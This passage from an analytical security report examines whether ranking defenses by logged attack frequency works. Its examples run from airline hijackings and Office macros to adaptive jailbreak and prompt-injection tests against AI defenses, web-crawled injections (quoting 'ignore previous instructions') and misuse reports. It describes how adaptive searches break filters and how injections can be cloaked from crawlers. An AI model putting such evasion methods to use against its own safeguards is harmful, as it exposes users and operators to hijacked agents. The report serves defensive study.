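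These studies don't settle how common displacement is, but they do show what a ranking rule leaves out. Suppose a repair blocks some attacks, a fraction *s* of them reappear in another form, and each of those does *h* times the harm of the original. The repair then keeps only

1 − *s* × *h*

of its apparent value. If half of the attackers move to an equally harmful method, the repair is worth half as much as it seemed. If the new method does twice the harm, the repair is worth nothing. Spillover benefits make *s* negative, so the repair is worth more than it seemed.

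A frequency ranking in effect sets *s* to zero for every repair, so it overrates repairing a common weakness if attackers have an easy alternative. A single organization may not notice the error, because the displaced attacks can hit someone else. Airlines recorded fewer hijackings after 1973, but their records would not have shown any additional assassinations.

Attackers may also turn to a method that has never succeeded before. Sandler points out that two groups had tried to use airliners as bombs before 2001. In 1986, hijackers seized a Pan American plane in Karachi and meant to crash it into an Israeli city. In 1994, hijackers of an Air France flight from Algiers intended to crash it into Paris. Commandos stormed both planes on the ground. On September 10, 2001, a count of completed attacks of this kind would have been zero, despite at least two attempts. Sandler finds it "rather incomprehensible"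 that the authorities had dismissed the possibility. Hindsight makes the two attempts look more telling than they were, since terrorists have tried many things that nobody later carried out, but logging failed attempts still gives defenders something to investigate.

### How criminals replaced the Office macro

Digital attacks provide better evidence of switching, because security companies can sometimes track a group as it changes methods. For years, criminals emailed Office documents containing malicious macros (small programs inside the documents) and persuaded people to turn them on. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block one type of macro by default, and in February 2022 that it would block the more common type, VBA, in files from the internet. The changes began to reach users in 2022.

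The email security company Proofpoint reported in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that criminals' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns that used container files (which bundle other files together, as a ZIP archive does) or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. The number that used shortcut files rose by 1,675%, but such a large percentage may reflect a very low starting point. A rise from 4 campaigns to 71 would produce it.

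At least ten groups that Proofpoint tracks began using shortcut files after February 2022. The group behind the Emotet malware ran large macro campaigns in March, went quiet in April, and then tried other file types. This evidence is more direct than that from the terrorism studies because it shows known attackers changing methods after a defense was announced.

Some attackers changed their methods less than it appears from the figures. Windows marks files that come from the internet, and Office uses the mark to decide which macros to block. When criminals put a document inside a container file, Windows marked the container but not the document. The victim still had to turn on the macro. An analyst who sorts attacks by attachment type would record a new method, while one who sorts them by how the malicious code runs would record the old one.

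Proofpoint's numbers also cover only campaigns that its researchers analyzed by hand, and they don't measure emails sent or computers infected. According to Computer Weekly, Proofpoint counted just under 70 campaigns using VBA macros in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022, a drop of about 49. A 175% rise in container and shortcut campaigns would offset that drop only if there were at least 28 of them to begin with. So the percentages don't show whether the block reduced the total number of attacks or only changed their form.

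The new methods did not last as long as macros had. HTML smuggling, which hides malicious code in a web page attached to an email, rose sharply from June 2022. Cybersecurity Dive reports that two groups used it first and others adopted it after October. By December, several groups were using PDF attachments. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals who had stopped relying on predictable methods and often copied any group that found something that worked. Macros did not return, and IBM found that spam carrying documents with VBA macros fell by 93% in a year, with almost none after late March 2023.

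Defenders who correctly predict that attackers will switch methods may still prepare for the wrong replacement. Proofpoint's researchers correctly predicted that criminals would move away from macros, but they first expected a shift to XLL files, which add functions to Excel. Use of XLL files rose only slightly and stayed well below that of container files, shortcuts and macros.

This quick change seems to contradict the finding by Allodi and colleagues that mass attackers reuse the same exploit for years. The difference is probably that mass attackers can ignore a repair by one company, but Microsoft changed the default setting for Office users everywhere, so the old method lost much of its value at once. Metal detectors likewise spread to airports worldwide within a short time. Last year's counts may therefore be a poor guide for a software maker that has just changed its own product.

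### Whether attackers avoid flaws with high scores

A widely used scoring system could have the same effect as a change in a default setting, since thousands of defenders might act on it in the same way. If defenders mostly fix flaws with high EPSS scores and neglect the rest, attackers might deliberately design their malware to exploit flaws with low scores, though Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence of this in 2023.

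Attackers could also try to manipulate the scores, for example by posting fake material on GitHub or Twitter to draw attention to a harmless flaw. Jacobs and colleagues had seen no sign of this either, and expected the many separate data sources to limit what any one attacker could achieve.

Attackers may have had little reason to switch methods in 2023. According to research that Jacobs and colleagues cite, a quarter of companies fixed less than 6.6% of their open flaws in a month. At that pace, many computers with high-scoring flaws remain vulnerable for a long time, and attackers can keep using those flaws. They would have more reason to switch if companies became much faster at fixing the flaws EPSS ranks highest.

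Many flaws had low EPSS scores before joining CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, but this is not evidence of strategic avoidance. EPSS's sensors tend to miss targeted attacks, so the scores could have been low even if attackers paid no attention to EPSS. Researchers could run a more specific test at a score threshold that many companies use to choose which flaws to repair. If attackers were avoiding the flaws that defenders repair, exploitation should be lower than forecast just above the threshold and higher than forecast just below it. This pattern would be hard to detect for long, because each new version of the model is trained on recent attacks and would start to give the newly popular flaws higher scores.

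### How long secret flaws last

The evidence on switching comes from attacks that somebody noticed. Attacks kept secret can't be counted that way, so researchers need access to the attacks themselves, which the owners rarely allow. One exception is a 2017 study by RAND, a US research organization. It covers more than 200 software flaws from 2002 to 2016, 40% of which were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years* explains that RAND got the data from a company that sells such flaws to governments and other customers.

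SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. Developers needed a median of only 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, which could then stay secret for years.

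RAND also estimated that outsiders find the same flaw at a rate of about 5.7% a year. In a collection of 200 flaws, they would find about 11 in the first year and, if the rate stayed constant, about a third within seven years.

Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, disputed these figures in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, putting the average life closer to one year and the maximum at three. Brown added that patching and disclosure had increased a great deal over the previous five years or so. RAND's average includes flaws from the early 2000s, so both estimates could be right for their own periods.

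The difference could decide whether attackers gain more by keeping a flaw secret. In the earlier example of a crisis that comes once in 50 years, an attacker could expect gains worth 3.3 from using a weapon every year. If the flaw is equally likely to disappear at any time and lasts 6.9 years on average, saving the weapon for a crisis is worth about 8.5. With an average of one year, saving the weapon is worth about 3.0, so the attacker does slightly better to use it at once.

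The RAND sample is small and comes from a single seller, whose researchers had their own skills and habits. More fundamentally, Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy mainly want to know how often a rival intelligence service finds the same flaw. A rival would normally keep the discovery secret too, so outsiders could not count it.

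An exploit's long life also doesn't show that anyone was withholding it. The seller's customers might have used it every week against people who never noticed, and those attacks would be missing from the victims' logs because the sensors failed. The RAND figures show that attackers could have saved exploits for years, which is a precondition for withholding, but they don't show how often attackers chose to.

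Another comparison suggests roughly how much the public record may leave out. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, publishes a list of zero-day exploits detected in use. Jacobs and colleagues took 162 flaws from this list for a dataset that ran to the end of 2022. One company's private collection, which ended six years earlier, was larger. The two aren't strictly comparable, since the list includes only flaws that attackers were caught using, while the company may have had flaws that nobody ever used. But a defender who used the public list to estimate how many exploits were available would have guessed far too low.

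The collection also contains a sign that attackers switch methods. Around 2007, software makers introduced new protections against buffer overflows, which are flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. Ablon reports in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that these protections changed which type of overflow developers exploited. Skilled developers who supply governments therefore seem to respond to defenses much as email criminals do.

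### A faster migration without recorded attacks

Defenders sometimes act on attacks that don't appear in any log. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them in recent months while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed as long as the methods have, and correcting code cannot remove them.

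The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to complete the move several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for their critical systems. They also support the US government's call for others to speed up.

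The companies did not cite any attacks that used the weaknesses, and they said the public was not in immediate danger. A frequency ranking would have counted zero attacks and left the migration unchanged. The companies reasoned instead from the weaknesses themselves, which they knew were real because they had found them, and noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. The log is also unlikely to give warning of attacks on cryptography, because someone who copies encrypted messages and breaks the code on their own computers leaves no trace on the sender's.

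This was an easy test of how defenders treat unrecorded attacks. The replacement already existed and the migration was already scheduled, so defenders only had to decide when to migrate. They would find it harder to act if they had to invent a remedy first, or if they only suspected that a weakness existed.

The case shows that a serious weakness can exist for many years without appearing in any public record of attacks. It is not an example of an attacker saving a weakness for later use, because the people who found these weaknesses were also defenders, who promptly told the government and are helping others prepare. It is unknown whether someone else found the weaknesses earlier and kept them secret, and the absence of recorded attacks is almost no evidence either way.

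The announcement also gives a reason to doubt that RAND's rediscovery rate still holds. That rate came from flaws that people found between 2002 and 2016. In 2026, two companies with comparable AI models made similar discoveries within months of each other. They have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, so this is not a confirmed case of rediscovery. But if similar models tend to find similar flaws, flaws will be harder to keep secret than when human researchers with different skills were looking for them.

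Other organizations have less information about the weaknesses than the two companies do. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they are restricting access to cryptographic research. This makes it harder for attackers to repeat the work, but a bank or hospital also can't examine the weaknesses and estimate how soon someone might exploit them. It has to decide how far to trust the companies and the government, and then weigh an early migration against repairs for the attacks it logs every day.

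## Experiments that test AI defenses against fixed and adapting attackers

Researchers can attack the same AI model with and without a defense, and let the attacker revise each attempt after seeing how the last one failed. They can therefore compare the results directly, whereas economists can only estimate how many hijackings there would have been without metal detectors.

### Two tests of the same defense

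In a static test, a researcher collects attacks that worked on earlier models, tries each one on the defended model, and reports the attack success rate. This takes little effort and tests every defense against the same attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker makes an attempt and uses the result to change the next one.

Static tests tend to overstate how well a defense works because the attacks are older than the defense, and the developer may have used them to build it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by running adaptive attacks on 12 existing defenses. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

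The researchers automated the attacks in three ways. The first method used the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. The second trained a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for progress. The third was a search in which one language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. Another model scored each attempt from 1 to 10, so the search could build on near misses. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times for each goal. The researchers also held a competition for human attackers.

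### Twelve defenses, most of them broken

Of the 12 defenses, some add instructions to the model's prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate filter to screen inputs or outputs, and the others run a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

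Two of the prompting defenses are Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Attack success rates were as low as 1% in static tests, but the adaptive search raised them above 95% for both defenses. MetaSecAlign, a model trained on known attacks to resist prompt injection, did no better, with the search raising its attack success rate from a reported 2% to 96%.

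The rates depend on the underlying model as well as the defense. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while reading material that contains injected instructions.

| Defense on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static success rate | Adaptive success rate | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
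| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The static rates come from a single standard attack template, so a larger fixed set of attacks might have succeeded more often. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

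More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they defeated every challenge. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the participants together broke all 29 and the search broke 69%. This comparison favors the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. The best individual who tried all 29 broke 75% of them.

### What the gap means for a ranking based on past attacks

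Like a static test set, an attack log contains attacks that people made against earlier defenses, so blocking all of them shows only that those attacks no longer work.

The value of a repair depends on *f*, the fraction of the loss that it prevents. In the static test on Gemini, MELON lowers the attack success rate from 30% to 0%, so a developer relying on that test would estimate that MELON prevents every attack. Against the adaptive attacker, the rate falls only from 100% to 89%, so MELON prevents 11% of attacks and the static estimate is about nine times too high.

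A developer deciding what to fix first needs only the right order, though, and the static test did better at that. On Gemini, the two defenses with static rates of 0% also had the lowest adaptive rates, and the weakest defenses in one test were mostly weak in the other. But the static test couldn't rank the defenses on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The static rate there was 0% with every defense and with none, so a developer with only those results would have concluded that the model didn't need a defense. The adaptive rate was 75% with no defense and ranged from 47% to 81% with one.

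Nasr and colleagues did not notice any completely new strategies among the search's attempts, which were mostly new wordings and disguises for known tricks. A log that sorted attacks into broad classes might therefore have already included the classes these attempts belong to. The experiment is stronger evidence that fixes based on past attacks fail than that logs omit whole classes of attack.

### How closely the experiment resembles a real attack

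Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large computing budget because they were testing whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. For each defense, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. When attacking the filters, they gave their search access to the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker can seldom see.

The query budget mattered less than this suggests. Across the defenses and models in the AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110. These medians exclude goals that the search never achieved, but the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Knowing about the defense helped only somewhat. Against MELON on Meta's Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without being told about the defense and 95% with full details.

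Feedback probably matters more. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot sees every reply and can revise the next message, much as in the experiment, but an attacker who hides instructions in an email usually can't see what the recipient's assistant did with them. They can practice on their own copy of the assistant only if they know which one the victim uses and how it is set up.

The attackers in these experiments had to defeat one particular defense, but real attackers can also give up or choose an easier victim. If most attackers stop after 20 queries, PIGuard is more useful than you would expect from its 71% result. An attacker who switches to another victim, like the one in the two-target game, may still cause the same harm there.

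The experiment also left out an important group of defenses, plan-then-execute systems. In these systems, the agent decides which steps to take before it reads any untrusted material, so injected instructions can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues excluded them because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. They also noted that such systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. For the tasks they suit, their protection doesn't depend on anyone having seen the attack before.

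### Learning from a handful of attacks

The best evidence for using past attacks comes from defenses that generalize from a few examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block whole families of them, instead of trying to build a perfect defense.

The researchers tested this with six jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, a language model took one successful example and tried to write 1,000 similar attacks. They then trained a filter on these attacks. Averaged over three target models, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6% and that of unfamiliar variants by 93.6%. In one variant, the attacker switched to a code that was not in the training examples. The generated examples accounted for much of the improvement. Without them, about 12% of attacks across both groups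 got through, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

Peng and colleagues chose the unfamiliar variants in advance, so this was still a fixed test. They warned that attackers who knew how the system learned might design attacks to exploit it. Later results from Nasr and colleagues give this concern some support, since adaptive attacks defeated all three defenses that relied on training against known attacks. But Nasr and colleagues did not test *Rapid Response*, and those three defenses did not keep learning after release.

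Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, tested a defense that keeps learning. After each session, an AI judge checks for harm. If it finds any, the system writes a general rule for preventing that kind of failure. In later sessions, it adds the relevant rules to the agent's instructions. The researchers attacked this defense with two programs that revise their prompts after each refusal.

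One program succeeded against the model DeepSeek V4 Flash 98% of the time with no defense, 97.9% with a standard filter called Llama Guard 3, and 17.8% with the learning defense. For the other program, the rates were 50%, 39.9% and 7.8%. The learning defense made less difference on models that were already more resistant. On Kimi K3, for example, it cut the first program's success rate from 19.4% to 10.4%.

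Much of the benefit came from early experience. In a test on another model, GLM-5.2, the success rate over a long series of attacks was 23.4% without the defense, 13.4% when the defense stopped learning after the first 100 harmful requests, and 9.4% when it kept learning.

These results show that a defense can learn from past attacks and still work against an attacker who adapts. However, the two programs were general-purpose tools that nobody had redesigned to exploit this defense, which Nasr and colleagues consider the essential step. An attacker who understood the system might use a different trick each time, or plant misleading examples for it to learn from. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the defense may be weaker against attacks that differ greatly from those it has encountered.

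*DARWIN* (2026) describes a system in which the attacker and the filter improve together. Training the filter against an attacker with a growing set of strategies gave some protection against attack families absent from its training, whose success rate fell from 54% to 26%.

### How many examples a defense needs

All these methods use past attacks differently from a frequency ranking. Peng and colleagues needed only one example of each strategy, so an attack recorded once could lead to a repair just as well as one recorded a thousand times. A defender who repairs every type of attack when it first appears can deal with rare attacks that would rank near the bottom in a frequency ranking.

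In practice, defenders may wait for more examples. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor, which employs some of the researchers, has been updating this way since April 2026. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, and each update took 16 to 24 hours instead of the 40 to 90 hours that staff had needed. The updated filter also scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 on three sets of attacks that were reproduced from published research and not used in its training. The score penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms.

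Each update starts from at least 30 examples. Staff can collect examples of a new jailbreak technique from their own tests or from published research, so they don't have to wait for 30 attacks. But when the system looks for unfamiliar harmful topics in customers' traffic, it alerts staff only to groups of at least 30 similar messages. If one such message arrived every two weeks, the group would take more than a year to reach 30.

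A filter's ability to learn also depends on whether it detects the attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) introduced a filter that retrains itself when it receives prompts unlike those it already covers. Ming and colleagues tested it on false claims about national territory. The claims were worded like ordinary text, so the filter never retrained and scored 19 out of 100. Sangfor's filter scored 99 after its update.

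Even a defense that learns perfectly needs an example of a new attack before it can respond. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response better suited to misuse in which each failure does little harm or the attacker needs a long series of successes. If a single answer could cause a disaster, a fix the next day would be too late.

### A competition with 271,588 attempts

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test with human attackers. In a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 AI models. They had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep the user from noticing. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a rate of about 3.2%.

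Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are not comparable with the 90% rates in *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose automated search counted a goal as achieved if any of up to 800 queries worked. Opus 4.5 looks weaker by that kind of measure, since participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

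The average success rate also doesn't show how unevenly the successes were spread across scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke only 35%. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others or drawn far fewer attempts.

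Some conditions helped the attackers. They could see the agent's whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organizers asked developers to turn off any extra filters, and most of the models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that may make them more resistant. But each attack had only one chance to work within a conversation.

The results offer some support for ranking by frequency. The researchers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, with about four strategies per attempt. The strategies' success rates varied less than threefold, from 1.6% to 4.3%, while their number of uses varied from about 1,150 to 138,500. Ranking the strategies by number of uses would therefore give almost the same order as ranking them by number of successes.

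The attacks that could defeat the best defense, however, were rare. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried each one on all the models. Only 44 had originally broken Opus 4.5, fewer than for any other model. Those 44 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who counted successes across the whole competition would give the 44 very little weight.

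The counts also reflected the habits of a few people, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person contributed a template that worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When a few attackers account for most of the activity, a single discovery can change the next month's counts.

Success rates can mislead when the attackers differ, as in the earlier competition run by Nasr and colleagues. For five of the six models that participants attacked both with and without PromptGuard, the success rate per attempt was higher with the filter. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 9.3% without the filter and 23.8% with it. Since the filter only removes suspicious material, it is unlikely to have made the models easier to attack. More likely, more skilled participants made a larger share of the attempts on the defended version, or people had learned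 from attacking the undefended one.

### Attacker cost as a measure of defense

A defense that attackers can eventually break may still be worth having if it makes attacks take too much effort. The usual attack success rate doesn't measure that effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a successful attack counts the same whether it works on the first query or the last one allowed.

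*TRACE* (2026) uses a simple alternative:

cost per success = average amount spent on each goal / success rate.

Dividing the effort per successful attack with a defense by the effort without it shows how much the defense adds. The same formula can compare models. Measured in attempts, a success in the 2026 competition took about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 against Opus 4.5.

A defense can increase an attacker's work per success by a much larger factor than it reduces the success rate, because the attacker also spends effort on failed attempts. In one run of 100 harmful requests, Le and colleagues' attack program succeeded on 98 without a defense, after an average of 4.1 rounds of revision. With the learning defense, it succeeded on 10, after an average of 10.9 rounds. If it also spent 20 rounds on each request that failed, the average number of rounds per success would rise more than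 40-fold, from about 4.5 to about 190, while the success rate fell about tenfold.

Rounds and queries measure an attacker's effort only roughly, since some attack methods need far more computation than others. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the computation needed to break a model on half of a set of harmful requests. They compared a small version of the model Qwen2.5 with one 14 times as large. The larger model took 20 times as much computation to break with an attack that uses the model's internal calculations, but only 2.8 times as much with ready-made templates.

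Templates took the least effort for both model sizes, so an attacker free to choose would use them and face only the 2.8-fold increase. Any defense can raise the effort an attacker needs only to that of the easiest attack still available. Additional safety training on another small model, Qwen3-4B, increased the effort needed for the template attack by only about 16%. It also raised the success rate of the attack based on internal calculations from 36% to 67% after ten steps.

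Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth, not to make them impossible. Their figures show that small open models are far from that goal. A full run of the template attack on 200 requests took between half an hour and an hour on one graphics processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. Nearly tripling such a small amount of computation would deter very few people.

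The value of a jailbreak also depends on how often the attacker can reuse it. An attacker who spends $1,000 on a jailbreak and uses it 1,000 times pays $1 per use. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on a large share of the dangerous requests in a field. The estimate also accounts for near copies, because ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten unrelated tricks do. Developers have to attack a model to learn how much it costs to break, because a log of failed attempts doesn't show how many more the attacker could have afforded.

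## What the records of attacks on deployed AI systems contain and miss

Laboratory tests show what attackers can do to an AI system with enough effort. Defenders need records from systems in ordinary use to learn what people outside the laboratory have tried. AI companies hold the largest collections of these records because every request to a hosted model passes through their computers, but they publish only summaries and selected cases. Other organizations search the web for attacks or collect accounts from researchers and the press.

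### What AI companies publish about misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company's investigators find cases through detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The investigators work out what the user was doing, identify who was behind it if they can, and ban the accounts.

Most company reports are collections of case studies, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives counts. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The Anthropic team summarized what each account had done and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

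| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defenses | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others in a network) | 6.5% |

The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose them because there was enough detail to identify techniques, so an account banned after one suspicious request would probably be missing.

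OpenAI's recent reports mostly cover other kinds of misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) lists eight case studies, including three on scams and four on covert influence operations. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes two more influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

Google has a wider view of cyberattacks because it owns Mandiant, a company that victims hire after a break-in. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on Mandiant's investigations and on activity in Google's Gemini models. The November edition also covers attackers' use of AI tools from other companies.

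Counting the case studies is a bad way to rank threats. Six of the ten in the two OpenAI reports are about influence operations, but that reflects what OpenAI chose to publish and may have little to do with how its users misbehave. Anthropic's newest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Cases chosen this way are useful for learning about novel attacks, but they can't show how common those attacks are.

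### Common techniques and dangerous ones

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Lateral movement made up only 0.7% of the observations, but no other technique was as strong a marker of high risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

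The scores are Anthropic's judgments, not measured losses. Anthropic may have given an account more points for impact because it worked inside a victim's network, which would make the link between the scores and lateral movement partly circular.

Multiplying the counts by these scores would hardly change the ranking. Malware development, with 560 accounts, is about ten times as common as lateral movement. If the malware developers had the average score of 46.8, the result for malware development would still be more than eight times as large as the result for lateral movement. The scores are a poor substitute for loss when calculating expected loss, because they stop at 100 and real losses can differ by factors of thousands.

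Risk scores also changed more than technique frequencies did. The most common techniques stayed much the same throughout the year, and the typical account used 16 techniques in both halves. But the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this rise. A team that looked only at the technique rankings would have seen little reason to change its priorities.

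### Prompt injections on the open web

Prompt injections are easier for outsiders to count than misuse of a hosted model, because attackers often leave them on public web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found more examples through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet.

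Many matches were harmless, for example tutorials on prompt injection. After checking all 31,206, the researchers kept 15,387 as real instructions to AI systems, on 11,722 pages. They sorted these by purpose, and some had more than one:

- 8,894 tried to disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce garbage.
- 4,093 told AI systems not to use personal or copyrighted material.
- 3,096 tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply.
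- 2,632 told the AI to drop its task for no clear purpose.
- 1,521 promoted a product, website, person or source.
- 13 tried to steal data.

Site operators had put 78% of the injections on their own sites. Many of these operators were defending their content against automated copying, so not every prompt injection counted is an attack.

The ranking also depends on what the analyst counts. Khodayari and colleagues grouped near-identical wordings into 363 templates. Of these, 54 accounted for 95% of the injections. The table shows the five templates with the most injections. A host is roughly one website or server.

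| Instruction to the AI system | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 2,722 | 373 |
| Tell a story about a given topic | 1,463 | 1,463 | 2 |
| Send the user to another website | 1,262 | 359 | 1 |
| Stop with an error | 1,181 | 1,025 | 5 |
| Repeat a fixed text indefinitely | 1,023 | 1,019 | 1,018 |

The last template ranks fifth by injections and first by hosts, but even the host count may overstate how many people used it. The study also found 1,017 hosts that sent instructions in a hidden field called X-LLM. That number is close to the template's host count, which suggests that the two groups are mostly the same machines, perhaps under one operator or running the same software.

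The estimated share of unseen attacks also depends on the unit counted. Of the 363 templates, 144 appeared only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next injection uses an unseen template is 144/15,387, or about 0.9%. Counting each of the 2,042 hosts once, with one template per host, raises the estimate to at least 7%. Neither figure is reliable, because the formula assumes independent draws and one operator can copy an instruction to a thousand pages.

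These figures describe the injections present on the web, not how often people add new ones or how often AI systems read them. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection in that copy.

Google carried out a similar search of Common Crawl and reported the results in April 2026. Its researchers looked for popular injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. They also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but most of these attempts looked like experiments. Google published no totals but reported that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint, a security company, published its own evidence of injections on the web the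 same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Both searches of Common Crawl found that serious attacks were rare, but both started from known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which a skilled attacker has good reason to avoid. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections openly tried to replace the AI's task, but many of the phrases they searched for do exactly that. An attacker can also show the injection only to visiting AI agents and serve Common Crawl an ordinary page. Neither search covered private emails or most social media.

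The injections that the search found rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues tried 100 of them on 13 models that had been asked to summarize the page, and the models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Adaptive attackers in the laboratory succeeded far more often, though in quite different tests.

### Jailbreaks that people share

Jailbreaks become part of the public record when users post them. *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen, Chen et al., 2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023.

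A collection of jailbreak prompts posted on forums counts each prompt once, whether 10,000 people copied it or nobody tried it, so it doesn't measure how often people used each one. Users who want to keep a jailbreak working also have a reason not to post it, since developers read the same forums.

The collection does show how long a known jailbreak can last. Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. They also found 28 accounts that behaved like adaptive attackers, improving their prompts over more than 100 days.

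### Case collections and expert rankings

MITRE also runs ATLAS, a counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. Its case studies include both real incidents and exercises in which researchers showed that an attack was possible. In one real case, criminals in China fooled a facial recognition system used for tax records and stole about $77 million. A count of case studies gives that theft the same weight as a demonstration that harmed nobody, so ATLAS is more useful as a list of possible methods than as a measure of how often attackers use them.

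The AI Incident Database has a broader scope. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group the reports about one event into a numbered incident. The database had more than 1,000 incidents by the end of 2025. They include accidents, discrimination and scams that use fake video, so many don't involve an attack on an AI system. The number of incidents also depends on what journalists find interesting, and serious prompt injection flaws that companies fix quietly are usually missing.

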